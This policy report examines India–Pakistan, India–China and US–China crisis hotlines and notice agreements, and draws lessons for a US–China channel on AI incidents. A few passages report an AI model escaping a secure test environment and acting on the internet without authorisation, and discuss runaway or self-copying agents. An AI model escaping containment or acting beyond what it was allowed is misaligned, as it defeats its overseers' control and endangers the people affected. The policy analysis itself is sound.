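Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, argued for such measures in South Asia over many years. He thought the first years after two rivals acquire nuclear weapons can be the most harrowing, and that India and Pakistan fitted this pattern. He considered treaties like the American and Soviet ones unlikely there, but believed that tacit agreements and confidence-building measures could still ease both countries' worries. The Stimson Center's toolbox was therefore a set of options for the two countries to adapt. Cold War hotlines and notices had come before the more substantial agreements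 between Washington and Moscow, so a modest start did not rule out larger steps later.

Some evidence also comes from the United States and China. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders misread a series of American actions as signs of a possible attack on China's outposts in the South China Sea. American officials told them through defence channels that no attack was planned, which helped to defuse the tension, according to *Risky Competition* (2022), a report by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group. The privacy of such messages matters. Crisis Group expects that once the public knows about a collision at sea, officials on both sides will come under pressure to take a tough line, leaving less room to compromise in private.

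Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, adds that failures make better news than successes. Haenle worked at the White House in 2009, when Chinese fishing vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, a US Navy ship, and says that direct talks with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. A list of famous unanswered calls leaves out incidents like this one. But this argument also makes the case for these measures hard to disprove, because supporters can always suppose there were more successes than anyone knows about.

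### The measures follow political will

According to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), written by a former Indian diplomat, Pakistan's army was already preparing the Kargil operation when India and Pakistan signed their memorandum on nuclear risks at Lahore in February 1999. Sood dates the first preparations to before the previous winter. The two governments kept talking throughout the fighting. On 24 May, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, telephoned his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, who said that the men on the heights were militants and that the Pakistani military had nothing to do with them. According to Sood, they were Pakistani soldiers and special forces.

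The hotline worked and a prime minister answered, but India received false information. A hotline can convey only what the people using it know and are willing to say.

Sood thinks Indian and Pakistani leaders have managed and contained escalation rather well once the first violence is over, and have been more restrained about nuclear weapons than Western commentators recognise. Sood explains the absence of nuclear threats between India and China in a similar way. Both have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and China has little reason to threaten their use over a remote region. On this explanation, the crises stayed limited because leaders judged that a larger war was not worth it, and they might have judged the same without border agreements.

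*Crisis brakes* (2025), a column by a Tufts University political scientist in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, goes further. Written after the fighting of May 2025, it names two brakes that have stopped earlier crises, neither of them a confidence-building measure: deterrence, the fear of what the other side will do in return, and outside pressure, chiefly from Washington. It argues that both are weakening. Indian elites celebrated the May fighting as a clear victory, and if the last crisis brought only gains, the column asks, "why have any guardrails at all?" It suggests a line between the two countries' national security advisers so that each can explain its red lines before the next crisis, but it holds that only a settlement of the conflict would last.

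This view also suggests why governments sign agreements when they do. Cervasio and colleagues point out that India and Pakistan made the 1988 pact and the Lahore memorandum when their leaders trusted each other, and they think such robust measures are unlikely without that trust. According to Stimson Center research from 2024, the existing nuclear measures are probably not enough to create real confidence while the two governments leave their core concerns unaddressed. In a 2013 commentary republished by the Carnegie Endowment, Toby Dalton argued that small steps were not enough and that India and Pakistan also needed symbolic leaps.

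Krepon had hoped that each measure would make the next one easier. A reviewer in The Book Review India (2018) concluded that "geopolitical realities" had defeated this hope. Krepon himself conceded, in an account for the Stimson Center, that the region "has not become safer" and that nuclear dangers were rising. This does not show that the measures failed, because the dangers might have risen faster without them. In a 2016 series for South Asian Voices, four scholars from the region reached different conclusions about whether the nuclear measures had succeeded.

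Sceptics of such measures between the United States and China point to limits on who may speak for China. Senior Chinese officers are not allowed to talk to a foreign military in a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved what they will say, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) adds that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody therefore wants to answer until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An American officer whose call goes unanswered may take the silence for hostility when China's leaders have not yet decided what to do.

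Michael Swaine, a specialist on China's military, has made a similar criticism for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. He argues that the existing agreements are "rules of the road" for ships, aircraft and soldiers during routine activity, and do little to influence the thinking of the senior leaders who would handle a serious crisis. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, he called hotlines and protocols useful but "woefully inadequate". He based this on more than fifteen years of crisis simulations and unofficial talks between former officials, officers and scholars from both countries. Most people in this debate have less evidence to draw on, though participants in a simulation know that nobody will die if they misjudge it.

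The American Foreign Policy Council, a research organisation in Washington, thinks American officials drew the wrong lesson from the 2001 collision between a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter. The officials concluded that they needed faster lines of communication, although the two countries had had a direct link since 1998. Haenle supports the channels but agrees with the sceptics on this point. He says that senior leaders ended the crisis by intervening, and that the working-level channels did not.

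Chen (2023) argues in *A Crisis in Communication* that the two governments need a foundation of trust before a hotline can work reliably. Freeman and McFarland write that China prefers to address the whole relationship first. Chinese leaders see the "root cause" of instability as Washington's refusal to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and to respect what Beijing calls its core interests, and they consider a new hotline a distraction from that problem.

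Sceptics of the AI talks reason in the same way. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, would welcome an understanding between the two countries and blames their leaders for choosing ceremony instead. Two days before Xi's state dinner in September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Prescott suspects that the new hotline may be only an agreement between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng to answer each other's calls. If so, it might not outlast their time in office.

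### The measures can do harm

The title of Freeman and McFarland's article refers to an objection that specialists attribute to Chinese leaders. A driver who wears a seat belt feels safer and so may drive faster. In Beijing's view, the speeding driver is the United States, which sends ships and aircraft close to China. If a hotline makes each patrol less likely to end in war, Washington can run more patrols without taking on more risk. Beijing would rather have the Americans stay away because they fear what might happen.

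China's defence ministry has said something similar in public. Haenle reports that in 2021 its spokesperson, Tan Kefei, objected that the United States could not ask for a hotline while adding to its forces in the region. Some Chinese scholars told Haenle that talks about how ships and aircraft should behave look like an endorsement of American operations. Others thought that contact between the two militaries could weaken deterrence by reducing uncertainty.

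Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want a hotline so they can talk their way out of the consequences of provoking China, according to Fortune (2023). They may not admire the Cold War example as much as Americans do. Mark Beall, an American who writes on AI policy, told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied, as Beall recounts in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

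According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese strategists have a further reason for caution. The strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a call that ended a crisis early would remove that opportunity. China's military also aims for "effective control" of a crisis, which can include escalating it.

China's conduct only partly fits the seat-belt objection. When its leaders feared an American attack in 2020, they welcomed reassurance. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call, and his ministry blamed the Americans for not creating the proper atmosphere. Freeman and McFarland conclude that the two governments may disagree about what counts as a crisis. A government may also value a hotline when it is frightened but otherwise see it as a licence for the other side to take risks.

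India and Pakistan's trust in each other's restraint has made limited force more tempting, much as seat belts can encourage riskier driving. Cervasio and colleagues attribute that trust to confidence-building measures, the two societies' long familiarity with each other, both leaders' ability to claim success at home, and the expectation that Washington will step in. The measures may therefore have helped to make air strikes feel safe. It is hard to say how much of the danger comes from a hotline or a list of nuclear sites, because the trust has several sources and Cervasio and colleagues single out American mediation as a safety net that gives each side room to manipulate the risk of war.

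Limits on forces raise a different fear, that a patient side can use them as cover. Suppose two countries agree that patrols will carry no firearms and that neither will send more than two hundred soldiers into a disputed valley. One side puts up a herder's hut. The next spring it builds a track to the hut, and a year later ten border guards move in. Each step is too small to justify abandoning the agreement, and the other side has promised not to bring in the soldiers who could have stopped it. By the fourth year the first side has taken the valley without a battle, and both sides may have kept to the text.

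Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that under their own proposal, a government that held back on military AI because it believed its rivals were following a code of conduct would be at a disadvantage if they were cheating. They think democracies run the greater risk, because their bureaucracies tend to enforce the agreements their governments sign. They therefore propose starting with something informal that does not require anyone to give up a weapon.

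They also describe a problem that has no close parallel in the older measures. If armies shared their methods for testing AI weapons, fewer of the weapons would malfunction. But better testing would also make a rival's weapons more effective, so a government would have to decide whether it feared accidents or effective enemy weapons more. Similarly, a drone could use lights or a radio signal to show how much it does without a human operator, but a signal that the other side trusted and misunderstood could be more dangerous than no signal.

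Some American politicians worry more about theft than about accidents. In May 2026, Semafor asked three senators about a channel for AI talks with China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted as a partner and thought the talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to the idea but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported it. Blumenthal's worry has some basis even for a channel limited to incidents, because an engineer explaining how an agent escaped may have to reveal something about how it works.

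### What each view predicts

People who hold these views expect different things from the same measure in a serious crisis, for example when soldiers have died or an attack seems close.

| | Routine measures prevent unwanted wars | Political will decides | The measures can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Officers use it, because both sides want facts, and a quick call stops a misreading | Officers talk in quiet weeks; in a crisis they wait for leaders, or repeat the official position | Callers use it to excuse a provocation, and take more risks because they can |
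| Notice | Officials keep sending it even when relations are bad, and the other side checks it against what it sees | Officials send it while it costs nothing, and delay or omit it when it would embarrass them | Officials send it selectively, and the receiving side relaxes when it should not |
| Limit on forces | Soldiers mostly keep to it even in a clash, so fewer people die | Soldiers keep to it until a leader decides that the ground is worth more | One side keeps to it while the other moves forward |

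Choosing between the views is harder than the table makes it look. India and China's border fighting in 2020 fits two columns. Horowitz and Scharre say that the border agreements did not prevent the fighting but probably reduced the number of deaths, because both armies mostly avoided firearms. A sceptic can accept this and still reply that the agreements failed at their main purpose.

### Four points of disagreement

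People disagree about whether anyone uses the channels when it matters. Refusals are easy to count because the side that called usually complains, while calls that settle something tend to stay secret. A fair test would include forgotten incidents, for which the main witnesses are officials with reputations to protect. As the Kargil call shows, an answered call can also mislead.

They also disagree about why some measures last. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites through several crises. A supporter would credit the design, since the date is fixed, no official has to decide whether to send the list, and neither side can gain much by stopping. A sceptic would say the exchange has lasted because neither government planned to bomb a reactor anyway, so neither gives anything up. Horowitz and Scharre come close to the sceptic's position on a promise to keep humans in control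 of nuclear launches. They think cheating would do little damage, because most governments would sign only if the promise matched what they already did.

A measure can be hard for a government to accept even if it takes no money or soldiers. When India and China exchanged maps of their border, no soldier had to move, but sharing each map seemed to mean giving up a claim, and the exchange stopped. The most helpful cases would be measures that lasted even though a government had to give up something it cared about, or measures that lapsed even though they required almost nothing.

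Another disagreement is whether political decisions explain the results. The evidence on timing is mixed. India and Pakistan signed important agreements in periods of trust, which suggests that good relations came first. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline just after the Cuban missile crisis, and Freeman and McFarland note that the United States and China began the talks that led to their 1998 presidential line after the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. If politics explained everything, two agreements between the same governments should succeed or fail together, whatever their wording. If one holds during a crisis and the other does not, differences in their design probably contributed.

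Design may also get round some political obstacles. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text line with a button to confirm that a message has arrived. A junior Chinese officer could press it without replying, and the American side would know that someone had read the message. This could keep Washington from misreading Beijing's silence, though it would not make Beijing want to talk.

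The last disagreement is about whether AI changes what such measures can do. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced systems could not understand broad guidance from a commander. That claim is out of date, because today's language models can follow an order to defend a position without starting a war. But a model that understands an order may still do something else. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of a secure test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet, as Prescott recounts. If such escapes become common, governments will more often need to tell each other "this was an accident", which strengthens the case for a channel for doing so.

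Governments will also find it easier to claim falsely that an AI agent escaped. A spy agency could send an agent into a rival's power grid and, if the rival noticed, have diplomats report an escape. Chinese leaders already suspect that Americans want hotlines so they can talk their way out of trouble, and an AI escape is a more plausible excuse than most. The login check in the Ningbo example could not expose such a lie.

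## Whether hotlines are used when it matters

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) in every crisis since the 1971 war, so its history shows how rivals use a hotline over many crises. Officers have used it effectively to handle small incidents and to arrange an end to fighting. It has rarely kept a crisis from escalating, and in the worst moments the most important messages mostly went through Washington.

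### Who speaks and what they may decide

India's director general of military operations is a lieutenant general at army headquarters in New Delhi. Pakistan's is a major general at General Headquarters in Rawalpindi. Both plan operations and pass on the army chief's orders, so a call between them is useful because each knows what their own army is about to do. Their weekly calls began in the early 1990s. Before that, they called when one of them saw a need.

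India treats its military hotline with Pakistan as a channel for operational matters only. On 12 May 2025, two days after the countries stopped fighting, their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) were due to speak at noon. They spoke about five hours late, according to The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025), because Pakistan also wanted to discuss other subjects, including the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 river-sharing agreement that India had suspended in April. An unnamed Indian official told the magazine that DGMOs may talk "only about operational details". When the generals did speak, they agreed to consider reducing troops near the border, and the Indian general warned his counterpart against breaking the ceasefire. This account gives only the Indian side.

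A Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) can describe what his army has done, complain about the other army, and agree on when firing will stop. He can't negotiate a treaty or admit to something his government denies. His superiors decide whether to stop fighting. Even the 2003 ceasefire, which the generals agreed on during a weekly call, followed a public announcement by Pakistan's prime minister.

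### From Brasstacks to Balakot

In the winter of 1986–87 India held Brasstacks, one of the largest military exercises in its history, in the Rajasthan desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistani commanders feared it was cover for an invasion. They kept their armoured reserves in the field after their own exercises, then moved some opposite Indian Punjab. In late January India rushed troops to the border. Pakistani officers had asked about the exercise, but the answers did not reassure them. The two foreign secretaries ended the crisis by meeting in New Delhi in early February and negotiating a staged withdrawal.

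The hotline worked technically, but a Pakistani general had no way to check what an Indian general told him about India's intentions. India and Pakistan responded in 1991 by agreeing to give each other advance notice of large military exercises.

According to Sood, the two prime ministers told their DGMOs to discuss how to defuse the Kargil fighting. On the DGMO hotline, the Pakistani side denied that its army was involved, as Nawaz Sharif had when he spoke to Atal Bihari Vajpayee. On the night of 26 May 1999, Indian intelligence intercepted a call between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was in Beijing, and his chief of general staff in Islamabad. India learned from the call that Pakistan's army had planned and carried out the operation.

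The prime ministers spoke again on 28 May. Vajpayee said that Indian soldiers had found at least one Pakistani army soldier among the dead, and Sharif repeated his denial. Indian officials began to suspect that Sharif did not know the whole truth, so they sent him transcripts of the intercepted calls through a back channel run by a former Indian journalist and a former Pakistani foreign secretary. Sood writes that Pakistan's generals had not fully briefed the country's political leaders. A leader may pass on a falsehood in good faith if his own army has not told him the truth.

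Sharif flew to Washington on 3 July hoping for American support. Bill Clinton refused and told him to withdraw. The DGMOs had nothing to arrange until then, and they met at the Attari border crossing on 11 July to settle how the Pakistani forces would leave.

In the stand-off of 2001–02, after the attack on India's parliament, nearly a million soldiers faced each other for months. The DGMO hotline plays no part in Sood's account of how it ended. India wanted Pakistan to stop militants from crossing the Line of Control, and in early June 2002 the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, got Musharraf to pledge to do his utmost to end the crossings "permanently". Armitage took the pledge to Delhi, where the Indians asked him to announce it publicly. According to Sood, firing and infiltration had fallen by 90 percent by late June.

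A Pakistani general could hardly have given that pledge on the hotline, because Pakistan did not accept responsibility for the militants. A pledge to the United States was also harder to break, since Pakistan was cooperating with the Americans in Afghanistan and had much to lose by embarrassing them.

India and Pakistan agreed in June 2004 to set up the second hotline, between their foreign secretaries, to prevent misunderstandings over nuclear matters. It lets diplomats discuss subjects that are closed to the DGMOs, but it is not known to have settled any crisis since. Within days of the attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, were in the region, pressing Pakistan to act against the group responsible and India to hold back.

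During the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, on an ordinary telephone and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, and Mukherjee denied having made the call. An established hotline helps prevent this kind of deception, because officers who speak on a dedicated line every week are much harder to fool.

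The clearest attempt to use the DGMO hotline to limit a crisis came in September 2016. Indian soldiers raided militant camps across the Line of Control after gunmen killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri. India's DGMO, Ranbir Singh, then told his counterpart what the army had done and announced that it planned no further operations. Pakistan did not retaliate openly, but it also denied that any raid took place. The denial may have mattered more than the call, because it left Pakistan's leaders with no acknowledged attack to answer.

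In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Indian aircraft bombed a target near Balakot, well inside Pakistan, and the next day Pakistani aircraft struck back and shot down an Indian jet. The best-known messages of those days went through channels other than the hotline between the two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs). Reuters reported that India's national security adviser used a secure line to warn the head of Pakistan's military intelligence service that India would not back down. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote in a memoir that an Indian minister had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for use. Pompeo then called Pakistan's army chief, who denied it and suspected India of doing the same.

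If Pompeo's account is right, each side wrongly believed something frightening about the other, and he cleared it up with two calls. The DGMOs could have exchanged the same denials in five minutes, but neither would have had much reason to believe the other. Pompeo could check what both sides told him against American intelligence. The two operations staffs spoke on 5 March, after Pakistan had returned the captured pilot, and India complained of firing at civilians along the Line of Control.

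### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow near Pahalgam, a tourist town in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility. India published little evidence tying Pakistan to the group it blamed, but most outside governments accepted the accusation because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and Pakistan said the next day that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

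Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it linked to militants. Two of them, at Muridke and Bahawalpur in Punjab province, were deeper inside Pakistan than anything India had hit since the 1971 war. India did not attack Pakistani military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory in nature". Pakistan said they killed 40 civilians, while India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan's air force claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, and the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four.

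India tried to use the hotline that day. Rajiv Ghai, its DGMO, told reporters on 11 May that India had tried to explain to his counterpart why it had struck, and that Pakistan had brusquely turned down the request and warned of a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman described the same contact as an Indian request for a ceasefire. He said Pakistan had promised to reply only after giving "the response that this act deserves", according to Dawn. The accounts disagree about what India wanted, but in both, Pakistan refused to talk until it had retaliated.

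The Stimson Center thinks the fighting could have ended there, because India had punished the groups it blamed and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. But the Indian government said Pakistan sent drones and missiles towards fifteen places in India on the night of 7 May, which Pakistan's spokesmen denied. The next morning India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and described this as a proportionate reply. To Pakistanis who believed the denial, it looked like a second unprovoked attack. A phone call could not have corrected that impression while Pakistan's official position was to deny the launches.

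In Kashmir the two armies shelled each other, and more than 50 people died near the Line of Control.

American officials at first kept their distance. On 8 May the vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". CNN reported that by the following day the Americans had received alarming intelligence, and that at about 9:30 pm Indian time Vance telephoned Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, to say that a dramatic escalation was likely. On this account, the Americans were worried before the worst night of fighting. The content of the intelligence is still unknown. The Stimson Center suggests that it may have concerned preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

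That night Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at India, and India struck at least 11 military sites across Pakistan. One was the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which is beside the headquarters of the agency that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

### The calls of 10 May

The best-known account of how the fighting ended comes from Chauhan, who retired in May 2026 and has spoken about it several times since. Most of the times below come from his interview with The Week, *Exclusive Interview/ General Anil Chauhan, chief of defence staff* (2026). Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (India's name for the campaign) reports a lecture on 25 August in which he described the Sargodha decision. *Why Pakistan Was Desperate For Ceasefire* (Kumar, 2025) gives the time the fighting stopped.

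| Time, 10 May 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 am, Pakistani time | Pakistan still says it will keep attacking for 48 hours |
| 9:15 am | Pakistan telephones to say that it needs to talk |
| About 10 am | The head of India's air force asks whether to go ahead with a strike on Sargodha air base; Chauhan says yes and asks for two more targets |
| About 12:30 pm | India finishes the operations it had already planned |
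| 3 pm | The two sides hold formal talks |
| 5 pm, Indian time | Both sides stop firing |

Pakistani clocks run half an hour behind Indian ones, which may explain the gap between 9:15 and 10.

In August 2026 Chauhan said openly that the delay was deliberate. Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) reports that India wanted to reach its military objectives before it considered a ceasefire, and that it had more waves of strikes ready. A Business Today headline (2026) carries the quotation *'We had not even executed half of our plans'*. In the lecture Chauhan said India's principle was that "the last strike or the winning note" should always be its own. One of the extra targets was an airfield at Skardu in the far north, but the weather there was bad, so the air force hit a base at Bholari instead.

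Pakistan's military spokesman gave a different account, saying that Pakistan "never requested for a ceasefire". According to the military, India had asked for one on the night of 6–7 May, and Pakistan answered on 10 May, after it had retaliated and at the request of "international interlocutors".

Reports from the time support part of Chauhan's account. Open's *IAF pounding of air bases, command and military infra forced Pak*, which covered the Indian military's briefing in May 2025, reported that Pakistan had sought contact on the hotline early that morning. According to Open's *Gen Chauhan established the credibility of Operation Sindoor*, the two DGMOs did not speak until the afternoon, when the Pakistani DGMO called. The delay of several hours is therefore well attested from the Indian side, but only Chauhan has explained it as a choice, and he had a reason to. The Indian government has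 spent more than a year denying that it stopped under American pressure, and deliberately making Pakistan wait would suggest that it was under no such pressure. Sushant Singh, in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, dismisses the August lecture as the official version with its gaps left unfilled.

Even so, both governments say they made the other side wait until they were satisfied with their own retaliation. Pakistan says it made India wait three days, and India says it made Pakistan wait several hours. Chauhan thinks Pakistan called because it believed its strikes had succeeded. By his account, Pakistani commanders did not know what they had hit until about 14 or 15 May. Each side could stop because it thought it had won, and Pakistan might have kept fighting if it had known the actual damage.

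The hours of delay carried risks that Chauhan plays down. He said that before the strikes at Sargodha, India had sent loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle in search of a target, to find radars in the area. One of them may have come down on the Kirana Hills, about ten kilometres to the north, which press reports link to Pakistan's nuclear programme. If so, an Indian weapon accidentally struck close to a possible nuclear site during the most intense fighting in a generation. In May 2025 an Indian air marshal had told reporters that India had not hit the hills, and there is no record of India calling Pakistan to explain the mistake. Singh thinks the main lesson of the lecture is that a government that presents its mistakes as controlled successes can set off a nuclear escalation without intending to.

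### The dispute over the American role

Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either government did, and has claimed credit for it since. In his 2026 State of the Union address he said that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war". India has never accepted this. The Statesman's *Why Pakistan sought a ceasefire during Operation Sindoor* reports India's position that it stopped only after Pakistan had contacted India's DGMO. Chauhan told The Week that nobody on India's military side would have sought the ceasefire, and that whatever happened with the Americans must have happened on Pakistan's side. Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026) reports his hint that Pakistan had told Washington about the ceasefire.

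Trump and the Indian government each seem to be describing part of what happened. American officials probably persuaded Pakistan, at least, that it was time to ring India, and the generals then agreed when the fighting would stop. Pakistan's spokesman says that mediators asked it to respond. The Stimson Center concludes that the United States played a major part in the final hours, that both sides preferred it as a go-between, and that no other third party was as effective.

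American mediation will probably be harder next time. QOSHE's *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), a partial reprint of an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that Trump's boasting has made it politically damaging for an Indian government to accept American help. Both armies have also spent the year since the ceasefire learning to strike faster and further. The essay recommends that Washington prepare and rehearse a plan for rapid decisions and support quieter channels between the Indian and Pakistani governments.

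### India and China's military lines

India and China still had no hotline between their military headquarters when their soldiers fought in June 2020, but local commanders had telephone lines at some border points and kept using them after the clash. In September 2020, while large forces faced each other in Ladakh in the west, five young men went missing near the border in Arunachal Pradesh in the east. The Indian army sent a message over the local hotline, and Chinese officers replied that they had found the men. China returned them a few days later.

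Other matters were beyond a local officer's authority. Late that August Indian troops seized high ground in eastern Ladakh, and hours later four Chinese tanks with infantry climbed towards them near the Rechin La pass. Dawn's *Two books and other stories* retells what followed. The tanks came within a few hundred metres of the Indian positions, and kept coming after the Indians fired an illuminating round as a warning. The regional commander told the army chief, General Naravane, who frantically called India's political and military leaders, including the defence minister, to ask for orders. A colonel ringing the Chinese post opposite could not have promised anything, because the head of his own army did not yet know what India would do.

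The two foreign ministers had spoken by telephone on 17 June, two days after the fatal clash, and each had blamed the other side. Corps commanders and diplomats handled the slower work of separating the armies, and the commanders met face to face many times over the following years. In February 2021 the ministers agreed to set up a hotline between them, and that summer the two armies opened another local line, in Sikkim. The crisis had shown that the lines between border posts connected officers too junior to handle it, and only the ministers' line addressed that problem.

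### Three jobs with different results

Hotlines have worked best for resolving local incidents, as supporters of routine measures say. The five men missing from Arunachal Pradesh came home during the worst border crisis in decades, and the weekly calls between India and Pakistan mostly deal with similarly small matters. Hotlines suit such incidents because both sides want them resolved and the facts are easy to check. Chinese officers, for example, had nothing to lose by admitting they had found the men.

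The hotlines have a poor record of preventing escalation. Pakistan disbelieved India's assurances during Brasstacks and gave false ones during Kargil, and in May 2025 it refused to hear India's explanation. Only the 2016 call looks like a success, and Pakistan's denial of India's raid may explain the lack of escalation just as well. In most of these cases the line was working, but either a government that had just been attacked wanted to retaliate before talking, or a government had already lied and its officers had to repeat the lie. This is close to what the sceptics predicted.

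Cervasio and colleagues think distrust and a lack of transparency limit the DGMO hotline. They recommend a direct line between the two countries' top leaders, so that each can tell a serious signal from the noise on social media. A leaders' line might help where leaders are misreading each other, as in Pompeo's story. It would not have helped at Kargil, where the prime ministers did speak directly and one of them passed on his army's false account.

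The hotline has been useful in a limited sense for ending fighting that has already started. In 1999, 2003 and 2025, political leaders decided to stop, and the DGMOs then settled when and where. Two armies firing along hundreds of kilometres of front need to stop at the same hour, and officers who trust each other's voices, if nothing else, can agree on one in an afternoon. But the hotline did not bring about the leaders' decisions, and in May 2025 it did not speed up the decision to stop.

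The United States handled the larger questions that the hotline could not. It had its own intelligence, it could reach the leaders on both sides, and breaking a promise to Washington would have had serious consequences. A Pakistani leader could also make a concession to an American president that he could never have made to India. Relying on a third country has drawbacks, since it may be slow to engage, as Vance was on 8 May, and it has interests of its own. No third country has comparable influence over both the United States and China, so if their own channel fails to carry a message, it may not get through at all.

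### Lessons for the AI incident channel

Routine use is worth copying. The Tuesday calls let the operators get to know each other, test the equipment, and notice when a call doesn't come. The hoax call of 2008 is another reason for routine use, and a stronger one now that software can imitate a minister's voice. A Chinese official who receives an urgent warning about an American AI agent should be able to recognise the sender and the format from the previous week's ordinary message. But the weekly calls did not make Pakistan willing to listen on 7 May 2025, so the AI channel's operators shouldn't expect routine calls to make the other side listen in a crisis.

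The operators will also need a clear mandate. India kept the river treaty off the hotline on 12 May by insisting that the DGMOs discuss only operations, though this took five hours of argument. Elmgren and Koh's proposal to confine the AI channel to technical facts would give its operators a similar rule, and it would be better to agree on it before the first incident. Within that limit, the operators need the authority to act. The DGMOs could stop the shooting because their own headquarters issued the orders. An operator in Washington who can describe a runaway agent but can't get the company to shut it down is more like the colonel in Ladakh, waiting for someone senior to decide.

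Deliberate delay is harder to design against. By Chauhan's account, India's delay on 10 May was rational because every extra hour let the air force hit another base. An AI incident could give the receiving government similar reasons to wait. If American software has damaged a Chinese port, officials in Beijing may want time to collect evidence, or to let public anger build before they hear that it was an accident. The kind of confirmation button Christian Ruhl proposed would at least prove that they had received the message.

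A better protection is to write notices that are useful even if nobody replies. Pakistan needed India's agreement on 10 May because only India could stop the Indian strikes. The sender of an AI notice is often in a stronger position, since its own company may be able to shut the agent down, and the receiving side can act on a notice like the one in the Ningbo example without replying. Officials who left that notice unread to make a point would mostly be hurting their own port. The exception is an agent that has copied itself onto machines in the other country, where the sender can't reach it. The two governments would then have to act together within hours, and deliberately keeping the other side waiting would be as dangerous as it was at Sargodha.

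## Advance notices, and the missile fired by mistake in 2022

India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear sites on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they had fired missiles at each other. Officials handed the lists to the other side's diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi at the same time, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to an Indian foreign ministry statement quoted in Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026).

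Notices might work when the hotline has failed, because they don't depend on anyone picking up the telephone. Four of the agreements between India and Pakistan rely heavily on notices, covering nuclear sites, large military exercises, ballistic missile tests and accidents with nuclear weapons. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and none of the four clearly applied.

### The list of nuclear sites

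In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan's leaders began to fear that India would do the same to their uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Mehmood (2024) recounts in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would respond to such a raid by striking nuclear sites in Mumbai. Both countries built up the air defences around their plants.

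In December 1985 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Officials needed three rounds of talks to put the promise in writing. The Pakistanis wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement. The Indians suspected that Pakistan, which had long proposed inspections, would use the clause to demand them, and in June 1988 the Pakistanis dropped it.

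The agreement has three short articles. The first bars both countries from taking part in "any action aimed at causing" damage to the other's nuclear installations. The second requires each to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations on 1 January every year, "and whenever there is any change". The third deals with ratification. The full text, reprinted in the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, sets no expiry date and provides for no inspections or complaints procedure.

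Only the 1999 lists are public, but if they are typical, the lists are too imprecise for aiming a missile. Mehmood found that the two governments gave positions in degrees and minutes without seconds, so each position is accurate only to about a kilometre. The point they gave may not be the site itself either. By Mehmood's estimate, the real site could lie anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. The largest such circle covers 113 square kilometres, about three-quarters of the area of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the position of a nearby town.

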